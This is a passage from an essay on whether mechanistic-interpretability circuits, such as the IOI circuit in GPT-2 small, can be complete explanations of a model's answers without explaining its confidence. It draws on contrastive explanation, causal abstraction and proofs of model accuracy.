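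This supports ignoring the total probability of "Mary", but not necessarily the odds of "Mary" against "John". Van Fraassen judges how strongly an answer favours the topic largely by the topic's odds against its alternatives, and for two tokens the logit difference determines those odds. However, he gives full marks to any answer that, together with background knowledge, implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. If the topic is that "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", a mechanism that guarantees this gets full marks whatever the margin. But no mechanism guarantees that the model produced "Mary" when someone sampled from it, so if that is the topic, the odds matter again.

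A why-question also presupposes that what it asks about is true. About half of GPT-2 small's sampled continuations begin with a word other than "Mary", and in those cases there is no choice of "Mary" to explain. The argument for answer-only explanations therefore works best for rankings and greedy decoding.

### Choosing a foil

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls the alternative in a "why this rather than that" question a foil and shows that changing the foil can change the explanation. A drought may explain why India had a famine in one year rather than in others. It doesn't explain why India, rather than another country with the same drought, had a famine, but a failure to store food might.

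Lipton explains why one thing happened rather than another by looking for a cause that has no counterpart in the case of the foil, the thing that didn't happen. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, where an investigator looks for a cause among the differences between two otherwise similar cases. Activation patching between two nearly identical prompts works similarly.

A contrast also makes an explanation easier to complete, because the explanation doesn't have to cover what the two cases share. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". In the IOI task, for example, the model has to predict that a name comes next whichever name is right, so an explanation of why it chooses one name over the other can leave out how it does this.

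Leaving out shared causes can also make an explanation more useful. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A full list of the smoke's causes might not help the owner, because many of them also keep the engine running. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, someone who wants to correct a model's choice of name may learn more from the few heads that separate the names than from everything that affects their probabilities.

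But "Why does the model give 'Mary' 49% rather than 90%?" is also a contrastive question, and the three-step procedure for IOI doesn't answer it. Under the theory, a researcher may choose to answer only the question about names, but other questions can still be worth asking.

Lipton also doesn't settle what an explanation must include when several differences have opposing effects, as the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers do in the IOI circuit.

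Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argues that "Why P rather than Q?" should come out equivalent to "Why P?". If so, explaining "Mary rather than John" might require explaining why the model predicts "Mary" at all. Lipton objects to the related view that we explain a contrast by explaining the effect and then noting that it rules out the foil. On that view, whatever explains why one runner beat a second would also explain why the same runner beat a third. But high altitude could explain a victory over someone who runs badly in thin air without explaining a victory over another high-altitude specialist. The objection seems right for language models too, since the repetition of "John" helps to explain why "Mary" scores higher than "John", but not why it scores higher than "the".

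### Does more detail make an explanation better?

The philosopher Khalifa counts neuroscience among the fields where contrastive explanation has proved useful. Philosophers of neuroscience have also debated whether every added detail improves an explanation of a mechanism. Levy and Bechtel argued that leaving out detail can make a mechanism's organisation clearer. Craver and Kaplan, who defend mechanistic explanation, replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that their view never required every detail. They call a description complete if it covers all and only the factors relevant to why one thing happened rather than another.

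By this standard, adding an entropy neuron doesn't improve an explanation of why "Mary" outranks "John" if the neuron never affects the order. It would belong in an explanation of why the probability of "Mary" is 49% rather than 90%. Even an answer-only explanation is hard to complete, because "all" includes components that change the answer on only a few prompts.

### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a neural network. Its main test swaps internal values between inputs. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result in a particular hidden unit, and then adds the third:

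1. Run the algorithm on 1, 3 and 5. The intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to the first input, but replace its intermediate sum with 9. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network by copying the hidden unit's activity from the second input to the first. The hypothesis predicts an output of 14.

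Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange-intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For n swaps:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

The researchers' main example is a network that takes two pairs of shapes as input and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. It has one logit for "true" and one for "false", and they take the larger logit as its answer, however small the difference.

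The test ignores confidence, but it is much harder to pass than an ordinary accuracy test. With three possible shapes in four places, there are 81 inputs. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, and replacing both with values from other inputs gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations to check. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a network can have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and still fail on some of these replacements. An explanation that covers only answers can therefore have strong evidence for its claims about the network's internal steps.

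Geiger and colleagues also give a reason to leave out detail. Suppose someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. The exact sizes of the logits are a similar distraction if a system uses only the top answer, but they matter if it samples, because they determine how likely each answer is.

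The theory doesn't require researchers to score an explanation by the top answer alone. Geiger and colleagues show that logit differences and KL divergence fit the same framework, and they write that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation. A researcher could define the network's output as its whole probability distribution and test an algorithm against that. Using only the top answer is therefore a choice that the researcher should be able to defend.

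### Proofs of a model's accuracy

An explanation of a model's answers can also support a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this with one attention head. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the head then copies whatever it attends to.

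A prediction is correct if the logit of the largest number exceeds the other 63 logits. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 17 million. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid most of these checks. They assume the worst possible values for the parts of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This is much stricter than replacing those parts with their averages.

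| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace some combinations with their worst cases | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Among short proofs of the same kind, those based on a more faithful simplification of the model proved higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

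These theorems are about answers, so they don't guarantee confidence. If the right number's logit is only barely the highest, its probability could be little more than 1/64, or 1.6%. A proof that the right number leads every other by at least m logits would guarantee a probability of

p ≥ 1 / (1 + 63e^(−m))

The minimum is 70% with a margin of 5 and 99.7% with a margin of 10. Gross and colleagues write that extending their method to the loss would take little work, since their proofs already compute the gaps between logits and then check only whether the right answer has the largest logit. The shortest proofs would need an extra step for sequences whose two largest numbers are close together, because they currently count the model as wrong on those sequences.

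*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses margins more directly. It studies networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, as in adding two numbers on a clock face. For each input, the proof uses the explanation to calculate the right answer's lead, and it limits how far off the explanation's logits could be. If the lead is larger than the limit, the network's answer must be right. In one example, the proof guaranteed 100% accuracy with one explanation and 0% with a rival. So a test that covers only answers can distinguish sharply between explanations, and the limit on the logits also gives some information about the network's confidence.

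### Tasks with one right answer

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, and each problem has only one correct answer. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes networks trained on this task as a classic testbed for mechanistic interpretability. It also points out that an influential 2023 explanation by Nanda and colleagues gave an intuitive algorithm but didn't show how the MLP layer computes the logits the algorithm needs. The explanation therefore left out part of how the network gets its answer, rather than how confident it is in that answer.

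When a task has one right answer, training pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, so even large errors in the odds hardly affect the output. In the table, a circuit multiplies the model's odds on the right answer by ten and splits the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions as the model does.

| Right answer's probability in the model | In the circuit | KL divergence |
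|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.55 |

The same error in the odds produces a divergence about 400 times as large in the last row as in the first. The models that find the largest of four numbers are close to the first row, because their average loss of about 0.004 corresponds to a typical probability of 99.6% on the right answer.

Ordinary text is often closer to the last row, because it allows several continuations and a model trained on it should divide its probability among them. Ignoring confidence is safe only when the model is nearly certain of its answer. A test with one right answer doesn't create that certainty, so GPT-2 small may still give substantial probability to other words even though the IOI test accepts only one name.

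Even when a model is nearly certain, ignoring confidence is safe only where the explanation gets the answer right. Every string given to Redwood's parenthesis checker had one right answer, but the scrubbed model had a high loss because it was very confident in its mistakes.

### Can a narrow enough behaviour make any circuit complete?

If completeness depends on the question, a researcher could choose a question for which the circuit happens to be complete. In Geiger and colleagues' formal account of circuits, a behaviour is a list of inputs with the output required for each. The circuit has to preserve those outputs after ablation but can do anything on other inputs, so a shorter list makes an easier test.

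Suppose a circuit passes a test if it matches the model's choice between two names on all ten prompts. A circuit that chooses at random has a one in 1,024 chance of passing, so a search through a million such circuits would find about 1,000 that pass. A badly chosen score can make the test even easier to pass. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* points out that if a model performs perfectly, a function that always returns zero matches its loss on every input. Such a function explains nothing about the model, even though it reproduces the behaviour being measured.

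Van Fraassen's critics similarly argued that his theory had no adequate way to restrict what counts as a relevant reason, so a strange enough relevance relation would let almost anything count as an explanation.

Part of the remedy for circuits is to name the behaviour before the search and then test the circuit on many new prompts. A circuit that chooses names at random has almost no chance of matching the model on 100,000 prompts. The behaviour should also be one that somebody had a reason to ask about before seeing the circuit. This rule is imprecise, but it would exclude the behaviour "gives the right name on these ten prompts".

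### Many circuits with the same answers

More than one explanation can also pass a good test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could run every possible circuit in isolation.

They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as combinations of logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Testing just two algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so even this stricter test couldn't establish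 which one the network used.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These results are evidence against calling any one circuit "the" explanation of an answer, but they only partly support requiring an explanation to cover confidence too. Requiring circuits to reproduce the network's exact output would probably eliminate some of the 85 circuits. That requirement wouldn't help researchers choose among the interpretations of a single circuit, because they all describe the same neurons with the same output. A researcher could therefore match the whole distribution and still have the wrong mechanism.

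Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. They add that stating those goals explicitly clarifies what to expect of an explanation. For an answer-only explanation, the goal would be to predict answers, including after specified kinds of intervention. They also acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but think anyone who expects non-uniqueness to disappear at larger scales should show why.

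### When readers take the claim too broadly

People can easily turn a claim about a model's answers into a claim about the model. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix lists the IOI circuit as an explanation of why GPT-2 small gets a low loss on the task. But Wang and colleagues tested the circuit on the logit gap between two names, and the loss depends on the logits of every token. Because the model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, its average loss must be at least 0.71, and nearly all of that comes from tokens other than the two names. A circuit with the right gap could have a loss of 0.03 or of 5. If specialists in testing explanations describe the result this broadly, other readers probably will too.

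The defender can fairly reply that a misreading isn't a fault in the explanation, just as an underground map isn't wrong just because someone uses it to estimate walking distances. But researchers choose how to describe their circuits, and "the circuit for indirect object identification" suggests more than "heads that make the right name outrank the wrong one".

### Conditions for a fair claim

These arguments support calling an explanation complete for the answer alone if it meets four conditions:

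1. The researcher names the behaviour and the kinds of prompt it covers before testing the circuit.
2. The researcher states the candidate answers, such as the two names or the whole vocabulary.
3. The circuit agrees with the model when the model is wrong as well as when it is right, and the researcher reports the two rates separately.
4. The researcher makes no claim about confidence, and doesn't describe the circuit as an explanation of the model's loss or probabilities.

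The third condition follows from the contrastive view. When GPT-2 small ranks "John" above "Mary" and "Mary" is the right answer, an explanation has to show why the model ranked "John" higher. A circuit that outputs "Mary" doesn't explain this, even though its answer is correct.

Wang and colleagues' circuit has a named behaviour and two stated candidates, but it doesn't meet this condition, because it reproduces only about 15% of the model's wrong choices. A researcher could narrow the behaviour to "choosing the right name on prompts where the model does so", and the errors would no longer count. That claim would be fair but much less useful, because nobody could use the circuit to predict when the model will fail.

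Proofs of accuracy have a similar limit. The models that find the largest of four numbers get an average of about 13,000 of the 17 million sequences wrong. The proof of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 sequences uncertified and doesn't show which of them the model gets wrong. Running the model on every sequence finds all the errors without explaining them.
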